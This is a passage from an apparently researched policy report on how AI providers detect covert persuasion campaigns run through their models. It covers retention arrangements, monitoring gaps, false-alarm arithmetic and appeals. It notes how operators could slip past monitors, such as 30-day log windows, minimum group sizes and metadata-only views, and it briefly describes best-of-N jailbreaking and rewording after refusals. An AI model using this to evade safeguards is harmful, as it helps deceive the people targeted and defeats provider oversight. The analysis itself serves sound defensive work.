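Customers can apply for either of two arrangements that keep their content out of these logs. Modified abuse monitoring does only that, so the customer can still use features that store data for it. Zero data retention (ZDR) also turns off some of that storage. For example, OpenAI's Responses API, a common way to request text, normally stores each response for at least 30 days, but under ZDR it ignores any instruction to store one. OpenAI must approve the customer for either arrangement, and the customer becomes responsible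 for making its users follow OpenAI's policies.

Both arrangements have exceptions:

- Uploaded files, batch jobs and fine-tuning jobs don't qualify for ZDR, and OpenAI may keep their data until the customer deletes it. An operator with ZDR who trained a model on past results through OpenAI, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, could leave its outcome data on OpenAI's servers.
- OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspect images for a person to review, whatever the customer's arrangement.
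- OpenAI can withdraw either arrangement from a particular customer for a particular model, after written notice. Under one replacement, Safety Retention, staff may read content that classifiers flag. OpenAI reserves this for investigating or preventing severe risks. Under another, Private Retention, it keeps encrypted logs that staff may not read unless the law requires it.

The terms exclude customer content from the logs but do not clearly exclude classifier results, so the logs may still contain scores for a ZDR customer. A customer who wants OpenAI to store its data in Europe must have ZDR, modified abuse monitoring or one of the two replacements. OpenAI will therefore not keep the ordinary 30-day log of content for a European agency that chooses local storage for privacy reasons.

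### The 2026 dispute over retention

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it began requiring 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs on every platform that offered these models, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the rule overrode the existing agreements of business customers who had zero data retention (ZDR). Older Claude models kept their existing terms.

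Anthropic wanted to use the logs to catch attacks spread over many requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. To limit the intrusion, Anthropic had software read the logs by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after software had flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access.

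Many customers found this unacceptable. Lutkus (2026) warned regulated businesses about putting sensitive documents into Fable 5 in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, many businesses declined to use the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and that it might lose business, but still called the rule essential.

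On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which would let software look for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, and that The Wall Street Journal saw the announcement as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

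Anthropic responded on 1 September with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which announced a similar system designed with more than 100 customers. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described this as backing away under pressure from enterprises. That is fair for those enterprises, but the headline overstates the change, because 30-day retention remained the default for everyone else.

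By late November, OpenAI was further along than Anthropic. Its documentation listed ZDR with Private Safety Processing as an option, with technical requirements and a setup guide, and cited the white paper OpenAI had promised for September. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still said Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would roll out in phases from autumn. In the meantime, Anthropic was letting eligible customers use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ZDR for their own internal business applications, without the monitoring across requests that it had called essential.

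### Where the data goes

Under OpenAI's new system, a ZDR customer's request goes through five steps:

1. The customer's software sends a prompt, and OpenAI's model answers it.
2. The prompt and response go into storage that the customer controls, and OpenAI keeps no copy after processing the request.
3. OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together.
4. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, and the customer receives the full alert.
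5. OpenAI decides whether to act. The customer can investigate in its own records and share some of them if it wants to appeal.

OpenAI also described a version that uses its own storage, with customer-controlled encryption keys. Anthropic's system likewise stores the data in the customer's cloud account and lets the customer hold the keys, but sends its flags directly to the customer.

| Arrangement | Where content sits | Who holds the keys | What reads it | What reaches the provider's staff |
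|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's default log | OpenAI | OpenAI | Automated systems, and staff if needed | Content and classifier results |
| Anthropic's 30-day log | Anthropic or the cloud host | Anthropic or the host, unless the customer adds its own | Automated systems, and approved reviewers after a flag | Flagged content |
| OpenAI ZDR | Nowhere after processing | Nobody | Automated checks on one interaction at a time | A limited signal |
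| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer's storage | The customer | OpenAI's software, across related interactions | Category and severity |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account, if it opts in | The customer, if it opts in | Anthropic's software, over a rolling window | No content by default, because flags go to the customer |

In both new systems, the provider's software has to read the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes a promise that employees can't see data from a promise that the company's systems can't. Customers need a way to check what the software does. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who works on privacy infrastructure at OpenAI, suggests technical guarantees such as remote attestation, in which hardware proves which program it is running. Tetali lists appeals and software updates among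 the remaining difficulties. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds that users of such systems must still trust the hardware manufacturer and the abuse monitoring.

The larger problem for detecting covert persuasion is that the customer may be the one running it. Anthropic designed its system with banks, telecoms companies and law firms, which want to know if their credentials have been stolen or an AI agent is out of control. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that these customers will need their own staff to review the alerts. If the fake-citizen firm held such an account, the alert about its invented neighbours would go to the firm itself. OpenAI would at least receive a category and a severity, but it would need the firm's help to see the evidence.

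Neither company offers these arrangements to every customer, so a small covert firm might not qualify. But it could be a client of a software company that does. Anthropic lets certain products built on Claude extend ZDR to their own eligible business customers. Anthropic's staff couldn't read a message test run this way, so the software company would have to notice it.

The announcements also focus on other dangers, and neither mentions influence operations. Anthropic names cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials. OpenAI's head of product policy gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later about remote access and security tools. Anthropic's special rules cover only its Fable and Mythos models, and the firm doesn't need those models.

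### Studying groups instead of people

Providers can also learn about usage without reading individual conversations, as with Clio, a system Anthropic described in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio turns the summaries into embeddings, groups the similar ones, and has a model write a title and description for each group. It removes groups with too few accounts or conversations, then arranges the rest into broader themes. Staff might learn that many people want help with local campaign posts without learning who those people are.

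The minimum group size that protects an individual with an unusual problem also protects an unusual operator. Suppose Clio shows only groups with at least 50 accounts. If the fake-citizen firm's requests resemble those of 5,000 honest campaigners, Clio will group them together, and the description will reflect what most of the group is doing. If the firm's requests are unusual enough to form their own group, that group will contain only one account, so Clio will remove it. A lower minimum would help the provider find the firm but would also expose honest customers with unusual work.

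Clio is better at finding operators who use many accounts. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the company's rules. Anthropic also runs Clio on part of its API traffic for safety investigations, where authorised staff can see more restricted results and link them to accounts. But it excludes some customers from this privacy-preserving analysis, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, so the analysis does not fill the gap that those agreements leave.

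### An eight-week test under four arrangements

Suppose the fake-citizen firm runs a test for eight weeks. On day 1 it asks for six short posts and profile biographies for 50 invented residents. Every Monday after that (days 8, 15, 22, 29, 36, 43 and 50), it gives the model the previous week's reply counts and asks for six more posts like the one that got the most replies. On day 43 it also asks for code to manage backup accounts.

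With 30-day logs, the provider never has more than five of the eight rounds at once. Any two consecutive rounds are enough to show the loop, but the signs of concealment are easier to lose. The firm asks for biographies and backup accounts only once each, 42 days apart, so the provider deletes the first request before the second arrives. A monitor that adds up scores over an account's history would also lose the earlier score if the provider deletes scores on the same schedule. A flag or an investigation during the first month would preserve the biographies.

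Outside tips often come later than that. If a social network reported the firm's posts on day 70, the provider would have logs of only the last two rounds, and after day 80 it would have none. The Zurich experiment had been over for more than 30 days when it became public, so a provider that learned of it from the news would have found no record of it in a 30-day log unless it had already flagged the account.

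Under ZDR, a classifier can still scan each request as it arrives. From day 8, each Monday's prompt contains both outcome data and a request to rewrite the winner, so a classifier built to detect this loop could recognise it from a single prompt, though one that looks only for harmful text would miss it. The provider might then keep a record that it had seen seven such prompts, but it could not go back and read them after a tip.

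Customer-held storage could preserve all eight rounds, but the monitoring software would analyze them together only if it looked back far enough. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic hasn't stated the length of its rolling window. If it is 30 days, the software would miss the link between the biographies and the backup accounts, as would a review of an ordinary log. A dishonest customer would also have a motive to delete or alter the record, so the system has to prevent or detect this.

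Under the strictest arrangement, the provider sees only metadata and reads no text. It would see a small group of requests every Monday, which could come from a shop writing its weekly newsletter. Account details wouldn't help identify the experiment either, because the firm running it pays for a single account in its own name.

The table assumes that the provider keeps usage statistics for all eight weeks.

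| Signature | 30-day logs | ZDR | Customer-held storage, 30-day window | Metadata only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of variants | Survive for 30 days | Visible only as each request passes | Visible to the monitoring software | Lost |
| Reply counts and requests to rewrite the winner | Survive for 30 days | Visible only as each request passes | Visible to the monitoring software | Lost, unless field names reveal them |
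| Sequence of rounds | Five of eight at most | Timing, and perhaps scores | Five of eight at most | Timing only |
| Biographies together with backup accounts | Lost, unless flagged early | Lost | Lost, unless flagged early | Lost |
| Weekly rhythm | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Payment details shared between accounts | Survive | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Match with posts reported on day 70 | Last two rounds | Lost | Only if the customer still has the text and shares it | Lost |

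For the flood charity, the surviving metadata would look much the same.

### The people named in the prompts

Suppose the firm pastes in a public comment by Maria, who lives in the flooded town and supports the mayor, and asks for a reply that might change her mind. The prompt contains Maria's personal data, though she has no contract with the provider and may never have heard of it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the firm is normally the controller, because it decides why and how to use her data. The provider is normally a processor, which handles the data on the firm's instructions. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* divides responsibility this way for commercial customers.

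Looking for abuse complicates this division, because a processor that uses the data for its own purposes can become a controller for that use and then needs its own legal basis. Many companies rely on "legitimate interests" for security work, which requires them to weigh their need against the effect on the people concerned. To process political opinions, the provider must also meet one of a list of exceptions, such as explicit consent, information that the person has clearly made public, or a substantial public interest set out in law. Maria's public comment might meet one of these, but a private message probably wouldn't.

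The GDPR requires companies to use no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than their purpose requires, but it doesn't set a number of days for keeping logs. A provider that wanted to keep logs for 90 days would have to explain why 30 days were not enough. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic justified storing data for "a meaningful period of time" without arguing that detection requires exactly 30 days.

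A controller that gets personal data from someone other than the person it concerns must normally inform that person. It may not have to if doing so would take disproportionate effort or seriously undermine the purpose of the processing, and notifying people in the middle of an investigation might well seriously undermine it. The GDPR does not apply to group statistics from which nobody can be identified, but it does apply to the processing of personal data that produces them.

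These duties restrict the firm more than they do the provider. The firm would need its own legal basis for profiling Maria by her politics, and has no obvious one. Data-protection law therefore gives European regulators another way to act against a covert message test, even if the harm is too small to fall under the AI Act's ban on manipulation.

The United States has no general federal equivalent, but anything a provider stores may end up in court. In 2025, a judge in The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that OpenAI later had to produce 20 million chats. OpenAI told its zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers that the preservation order didn't affect them because it had never kept their data. It is less clear whether a court could use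 a suit against a provider to reach logs that a customer holds.

### Should providers inspect more?

The best reason for more inspection is that the people being persuaded have no say when a provider and its customer negotiate the customer's privacy, but they bear the consequences if the customer deceives them. Keeping logs for longer would also help providers investigate message tests, which can last for months and often come to light only after they end.

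Providers also have reasons to let people read flagged content. Microsoft lets some Azure customers apply for modified abuse monitoring, but warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. Anthropic agrees that a person can confirm real misuse and clear false positives. Human review matters more for persuasion than for malware, because a reviewer has to judge who will publish a post as well as what it contains.

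However, most of the content a provider would read belongs to honest customers. During an election, that content might include a challenger's unpublished attacks on a governor, along with the campaign's figures on which ones work. AI companies have political interests, and the governor may be about to sign a bill that regulates them. Even if the provider's staff never misuse these records, a thief or a court could obtain them. Customers who object to inspection can also leave, as some did over Fable 5, and a covert operator can move to a downloaded model that no provider monitors.

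Keeping everyone's text for longer wouldn't be worth the small amount of extra evidence it would provide about covert tests. The loop is already visible within 30 days, and longer logs wouldn't show who publishes the posts. It would be better to preserve an account's full records once it shows a strong sign of concealment, and to let trained reviewers read them while logging their access. Anthropic's June rules worked roughly like this, although its public examples of possible triggers for review involved espionage, extortion and jailbreaks.

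A provider could also keep short notes for longer than it keeps text. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's system, cites the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who said that software can't detect behaviour over time without storing some information. If the provider had kept a note for 90 days that an account had requested 50 invented profiles, it would have been able to connect day 1 of the firm's test with day 43. The note would reveal much less than the profiles. But if the customer was a novelist, the provider would still have the note after deleting the chapter that showed why the profiles were requested.

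## What do false alarms cost, and who bears the cost?

If a detector flags a novelist because she once asked for 50 invented profiles, the flag does her no harm until the provider acts on it. If the provider suspends her account, she loses a tool she works with and the public gains nothing. False alarms like this can easily outnumber the real cases a detector finds.

### The arithmetic for a million customers

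Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 100 run covert experiments. Its detector has the 65.8% recall and 1.47% false-positive rate that Brown and colleagues measured for their hacking monitor. Human reviewers examine every flagged customer, confirming 80% of the real cases and clearing 99% of the innocent ones.

| Stage | Covert customers | Innocent customers | Share who are covert |
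|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the detector | 66 | 14,700 | 0.4% |
| After human review | 53 | 147 | 26% |

If each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take about 3,700 hours in total, roughly a year's work for two full-time staff. The reviewers clear nearly all the innocent customers, but among the customers still flagged, the innocent outnumber those running covert experiments by almost three to one, and 47 of the 100 covert experiments have been missed.

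None of these inputs comes from real persuasion monitoring. The number of covert experiments and the reviewers' success rates are invented, and the detector's error rates come from simulated hacking attacks. The precision after review also depends heavily on how common covert experiments are. It would be 78% with 1,000 of them among the million customers, but 3.5% with ten.

Reviewers might well clear fewer than 99% of the innocent customers, because they read the same prompts as the detector, and the innocent customers it flags are those whose prompts look most like a covert operator's. If reviewers cleared only 90%, 1,470 innocent customers would remain flagged, and precision would fall from 26% to 3.5%.

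Applying the 1.47% to customers also understates false alarms, because it is a rate per conversation and a busy customer has many conversations. If each of 50 conversations had an independent 1.47% chance of a false alarm, the customer would have a 52% chance of at least one. Long sessions also give a monitor many opportunities for a false alert, as Alfano and colleagues point out. They tested their hacking classifier on benign sessions of up to about a million tokens (words or parts of words). A provider could wait for several flags before suspecting a customer, but it would then miss more real cases.

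For half of the flagged customers to be covert before any human review, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.0066% of innocent customers, or one in 15,000. The *Embarrassingly Simple Detector* for model extraction produced almost no false alarms in its tests, so very low rates are possible for some tasks. But it looked for traffic that differs from ordinary use, and ordinary customers also test messages.

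### Which honest customers look suspicious?

No provider publishes its false alarms by line of business or language, so for most groups the risk must be inferred from the usage signatures. Marketing agencies are probably the most exposed, because their ordinary work shares several signs with covert operations and they send enough requests to give a detector many chances to make a mistake.

Political campaigns face a similar risk, especially just before an election. A public-health body might compare a frightening vaccination message with a reassuring one, then rewrite whichever works better in the voice of a neighbour or a nurse. A classifier might treat this as manipulation because the messages are meant to change behaviour. Persuasion researchers have the most difficulty showing from their prompts alone that their work is legitimate, because a study may have to hide its purpose from participants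 until the debriefing.

People who write in a second language may also attract suspicion. They often ask a model to make their text sound like a native speaker's, which resembles a covert operator's request to hide where a message comes from. Existing research on how moderation systems treat different languages doesn't test this situation.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review earlier studies in which classifiers labelled African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other English. They also tested five openly available moderation systems in eleven languages, using harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. One of the larger models wrongly flagged 26% of these sentences in English, 31% in Polish and 20% in Hindi written in Latin letters.

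The low figure for Hindi is misleading. The same model missed 77% of the hateful Hindi sentences that contained no slurs or open insults, compared with 9% in English, so it probably raised fewer false alarms because it was worse at interpreting Hindi. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found a similar gap in how often safety classifiers flagged requests to write misinformation. One classifier flagged fewer than 10% of the requests in Igbo, a Nigerian language, but often 30% to 50% or more in other languages.

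These studies are good evidence that error rates differ across languages and dialects. They don't show that second-language writers would trigger more false alarms in a persuasion monitor, and in some languages the bigger problem could be missed operations. Human review can help if reviewers know enough about the writer. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and others in which people who knew a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

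### What the ban figures leave out

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many users appeal and how many appeals succeed. The table draws on Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025, 2026) and its archived figures for late 2025. The percentages are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals as a share of bans |
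|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. This could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that it reviewed appeals more generously, or that different kinds of users appealed. The reasons for bans may also have changed. The 2026 edition lists breaches of Anthropic's terms of service and its rules on supported countries, but the early 2025 edition mentions only the usage policy.

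None of these percentages is a false-positive rate, which would require knowing how many legitimate accounts Anthropic monitored and how many of those it wrongly banned. Successful appeals are probably a poor count of wrongful bans, because about 97% of bans in early 2026 led to no appeal. Some of those users were presumably guilty or had throwaway accounts, and others may have been innocent and given up. Anthropic also doesn't separate API customers from chat users, or bans for influence operations from other bans.

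OpenAI publishes less about this. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, but no overall number of bans or appeals. The company also files a report under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the report covers EU users of ChatGPT, its search feature, custom chatbots, the Sora video tool and a developer forum. The list doesn't include the API. The report also counts some warnings as suspensions. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain features of Claude.ai from May to December 2025.

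Social networks and other online platforms reverse a much larger share of appealed decisions. The European Commission puts it at 30% of 165 million appeals since the Act began to apply. The figure shows that first decisions about content are often wrong, but it isn't a fair standard for account bans because it also covers the removal of individual posts.

### Suspensions that the companies reversed

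Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) describes the best-documented mistake involving a business. On 17 April 2026, Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Employees lost their conversation histories and Claude's connections to their other software. Anthropic cited a policy violation without specifying the rule, and Belo could appeal only through a web form. Belo got its access back after 15 hours, and NDTV reports that the suspension was a false positive.

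OpenAI made a broader error on 5 June, when a fault incorrectly suspended some users' accounts, according to company status updates reproduced in Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026). OpenAI reported a fix less than three hours after it began investigating, but the updates don't give the number of accounts suspended.

In November, Google disabled a developer's whole account while he was trying to complete an identity check for its coding app, Antigravity. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that Google restored the account within a day and blamed its protections against account hijacking, not his use of AI. Google also said that customers who break its AI rules normally get a warning and then lose access to that one AI service, not to their email and photos.

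These cases show how much damage an automated mistake can cause before anyone corrects it, but none involved message testing, so they don't show how often honest testers lose access. Belo's complaint and the developer's both spread widely on social media, and the developer had heard directly from someone at Google DeepMind. As Sharma notes, most people in his position have only an appeal form.

A short suspension can also hurt people who have no contract with the provider. If the maker of the fundraising tool lost its account for 15 hours on the day after a flood, hundreds of charities might miss the hours when donors are most likely to give.

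### Fewer false alarms in biology and hacking

Providers can reduce false alarms once they know which harmless requests their systems are blocking. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, because it thought help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that an August update reduced this rerouting by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier.

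In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the company's hacking safeguards would intervene about 60% less often per Claude Code session. Some of that reduction came from a rule change that allows the new model to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's system card adds that the safeguards keep a wide safety margin and will still block some harmless work.

Anthropic gives percentage reductions without the original false-positive rates, so readers can't tell how many false alarms remain. In the million-customer example, an 85% reduction would leave about 22 innocent customers after review instead of 147 and raise precision from 26% to 70%.

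But the method may not transfer well to persuasion. A biology classifier can learn that a question about a blood test is harmless, but a persuasion classifier can't determine who will publish a post, however its rules are rewritten. Switching to a weaker model wouldn't help either, because writing short posts doesn't require a strong one.

### When is it worth acting?

A wrongful ban harms the customer and its clients, while a missed operation harms the people it deceives. The provider suffers only part of the harm in either case, mainly through lost business or a damaged reputation, so its commercial interests are a poor guide to how cautious it should be.

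Many of the published operations reached almost nobody, but a few missed cases could be very serious, because harassing one exile might cause more harm than many posts that nobody reads. In its February report, OpenAI said a Chinese user had described tactics for targeting dissidents and critics around the world, and it found online activity consistent with some of those tactics.

Let *p* be the probability that a customer is running a covert operation, *B* the harm that an action would prevent if so, and *C* the cost of the action if the customer is honest. Acting is better than doing nothing when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

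p × B > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose a typical covert operation would do 100 points of harm if the provider did nothing. The table compares three responses using invented values. It splits rate limits into two cases because their effect depends on how the operator persuades people.

| Response | Harm prevented (B) | Cost to an honest customer (C) | Worthwhile when p is above |
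|---|---|---|---|
| Question to the customer | 10 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Rate limit on a conversational test | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| Rate limit on a test of written posts | 2 | 10 | 83% |
| Ban | 70 | 100 | 59% |

Asking a customer a question requires little evidence because an honest agency can usually answer in a few minutes. A ban requires much stronger evidence because it can stop a business from working. It also prevents only 70 of the 100 points of harm, since the operator may move elsewhere. A rate limit, which caps how many requests a customer can send, would slow an operation that needs a model for every reply. It would do little against an email test, which needs very few calls, but it could seriously disrupt a retailer that writes thousands of product descriptions.

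These thresholds compare each response with doing nothing. If the provider can ask a question first, banning has to be better than asking. A ban prevents 60 more points of harm than asking but does 99.5 more points of harm to an honest customer, which raises the threshold for a ban to about 62%.

In the million-customer example, only 0.4% of the customers flagged by the detector are covert, so with these values an automatic flag doesn't justify even asking the customer a question. After human review the share is 26%, which is high enough to justify asking but far too low to justify a ban.

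The customers' answers can then change the odds that a given customer is covert. Suppose 90% of the honest customers give a satisfactory explanation and 80% of the covert ones don't. About 42 covert customers and 15 honest ones would fail, so 74% of those who failed would be covert, and banning them would be worthwhile. The provider would have stopped 42 of the original 100 covert experiments and wrongly banned 15 customers. Banning everyone left after human review would have stopped 53 experiments but wrongly banned 147 customers.

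The more harm a suspected operation would do, the lower the threshold for a ban. If it would do 1,000 points of harm, and a ban would still prevent 70% of it, banning would be better than doing nothing once the probability that the operation is real exceeded 12.5%. If it would do only 10 points, the threshold would be 93%. On equally strong evidence, a provider might therefore suspend an account that seems to be impersonating a dissident but only question one that seems to be writing fake restaurant reviews. The provider would still have to estimate the harm, and research on persuasion offers little help with that.

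### Notice, explanation and appeal

Customers can't correct a mistake they don't know about. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company "may" notify users of a decision and its reasons, but doesn't commit to it. If a restriction is hidden, a customer may also blame the model for poor work. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised in June for hidden restrictions on AI development in Fable 5. Anthropic agreed to make them visible and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the restrictions.

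Telling a covert operator that it is under investigation gives it a chance to delete evidence or move to another provider. That justifies withholding notice during an investigation, but not after a ban, since the operator will see that its software has stopped working.

An explanation should at least identify the rule and the requests that led to the decision, and Belo received neither. A marketing agency flagged for a set of 50 resident profiles can show that they belonged to an audience simulation if it is told that the profiles were the problem. If it is told only that it broke the usage policy, it has to defend every request it has sent.

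Operators can also learn what to avoid from detailed explanations. The Malaysian operators had already bargained with Claude over wording after a refusal. A provider can reduce this risk by describing the suspected deception without revealing the score, threshold or combination of signs used to flag it. Some operators will still learn from the description, but honest customers need at least that much information to defend themselves.

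OpenAI lets customers appeal by email or through its support service, but a customer who loses may have no further recourse. *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (Madbaron, 2026), a forum thread, is clear evidence of this limit. In it, a support representative said that once OpenAI has issued a final appeal decision, support can't reverse it or start another review. The thread is weak evidence that the ban itself was wrongful, because the user blamed the June error, but the representative replied that the ban came a day earlier and that specialists had reviewed it manually.

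Covert operators can appeal too, and may submit forged client letters. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026, so checking every document by hand would be expensive. A provider could prioritize businesses whose clients have also lost access and campaigns close to an election, but dishonest customers would quickly learn to claim they qualify.

Independent review would give customers some protection from a provider judging its own mistakes, but reviewers need to see the content in dispute. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and online platforms, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms couldn't or wouldn't supply that content in the vast majority of its account-suspension cases. An AI provider might have the same difficulty with a customer who has zero data retention for privacy, because the prompts that might clear the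 customer would be gone unless the customer had kept its own copies.

### Registering research in advance

Researchers could avoid many false alarms by telling the provider about a study before it begins. They would submit the study plan, consent form, debriefing text, any ethics approval, the account they intended to use and the study dates. If a monitor later found a prompt instructing a chatbot to persuade people covertly, a reviewer could compare it with the plan.

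Anthropic already runs programmes that vet security and life-science professionals and give those who pass models with less restrictive safeguards. A programme for persuasion researchers could be simpler, because most of them need protection from a mistaken suspension more than they need a stronger model. They might also need an exception to the rule against letting participants think they are talking to a human.

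A customer could use registration to disguise what they are doing, since even an ethics review didn't prevent the Zurich experiment. The provider should therefore accept registration as an explanation only for the activity described in the plan, and keep monitoring the account. If researchers running a registered study of 2,000 consenting readers began asking for backup social media accounts, the provider should investigate them as it would any other customer.

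Registration also favours researchers at institutions that a provider recognises. Journalists, small charities and independent researchers may have no ethics board. A provider could also refuse a study that might embarrass it. Identity checks may exclude people for reasons unrelated to their work. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, complained that Anthropic suspended their accounts after verification. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

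If registration were voluntary, the provider would not become the gatekeeper for all persuasion research. Researchers who didn't register would keep their ordinary access, and the provider would not treat their choice as evidence of deception. They would still face a greater risk of false alarms than registered researchers, so the provider should ask them for a consent form before considering a ban.
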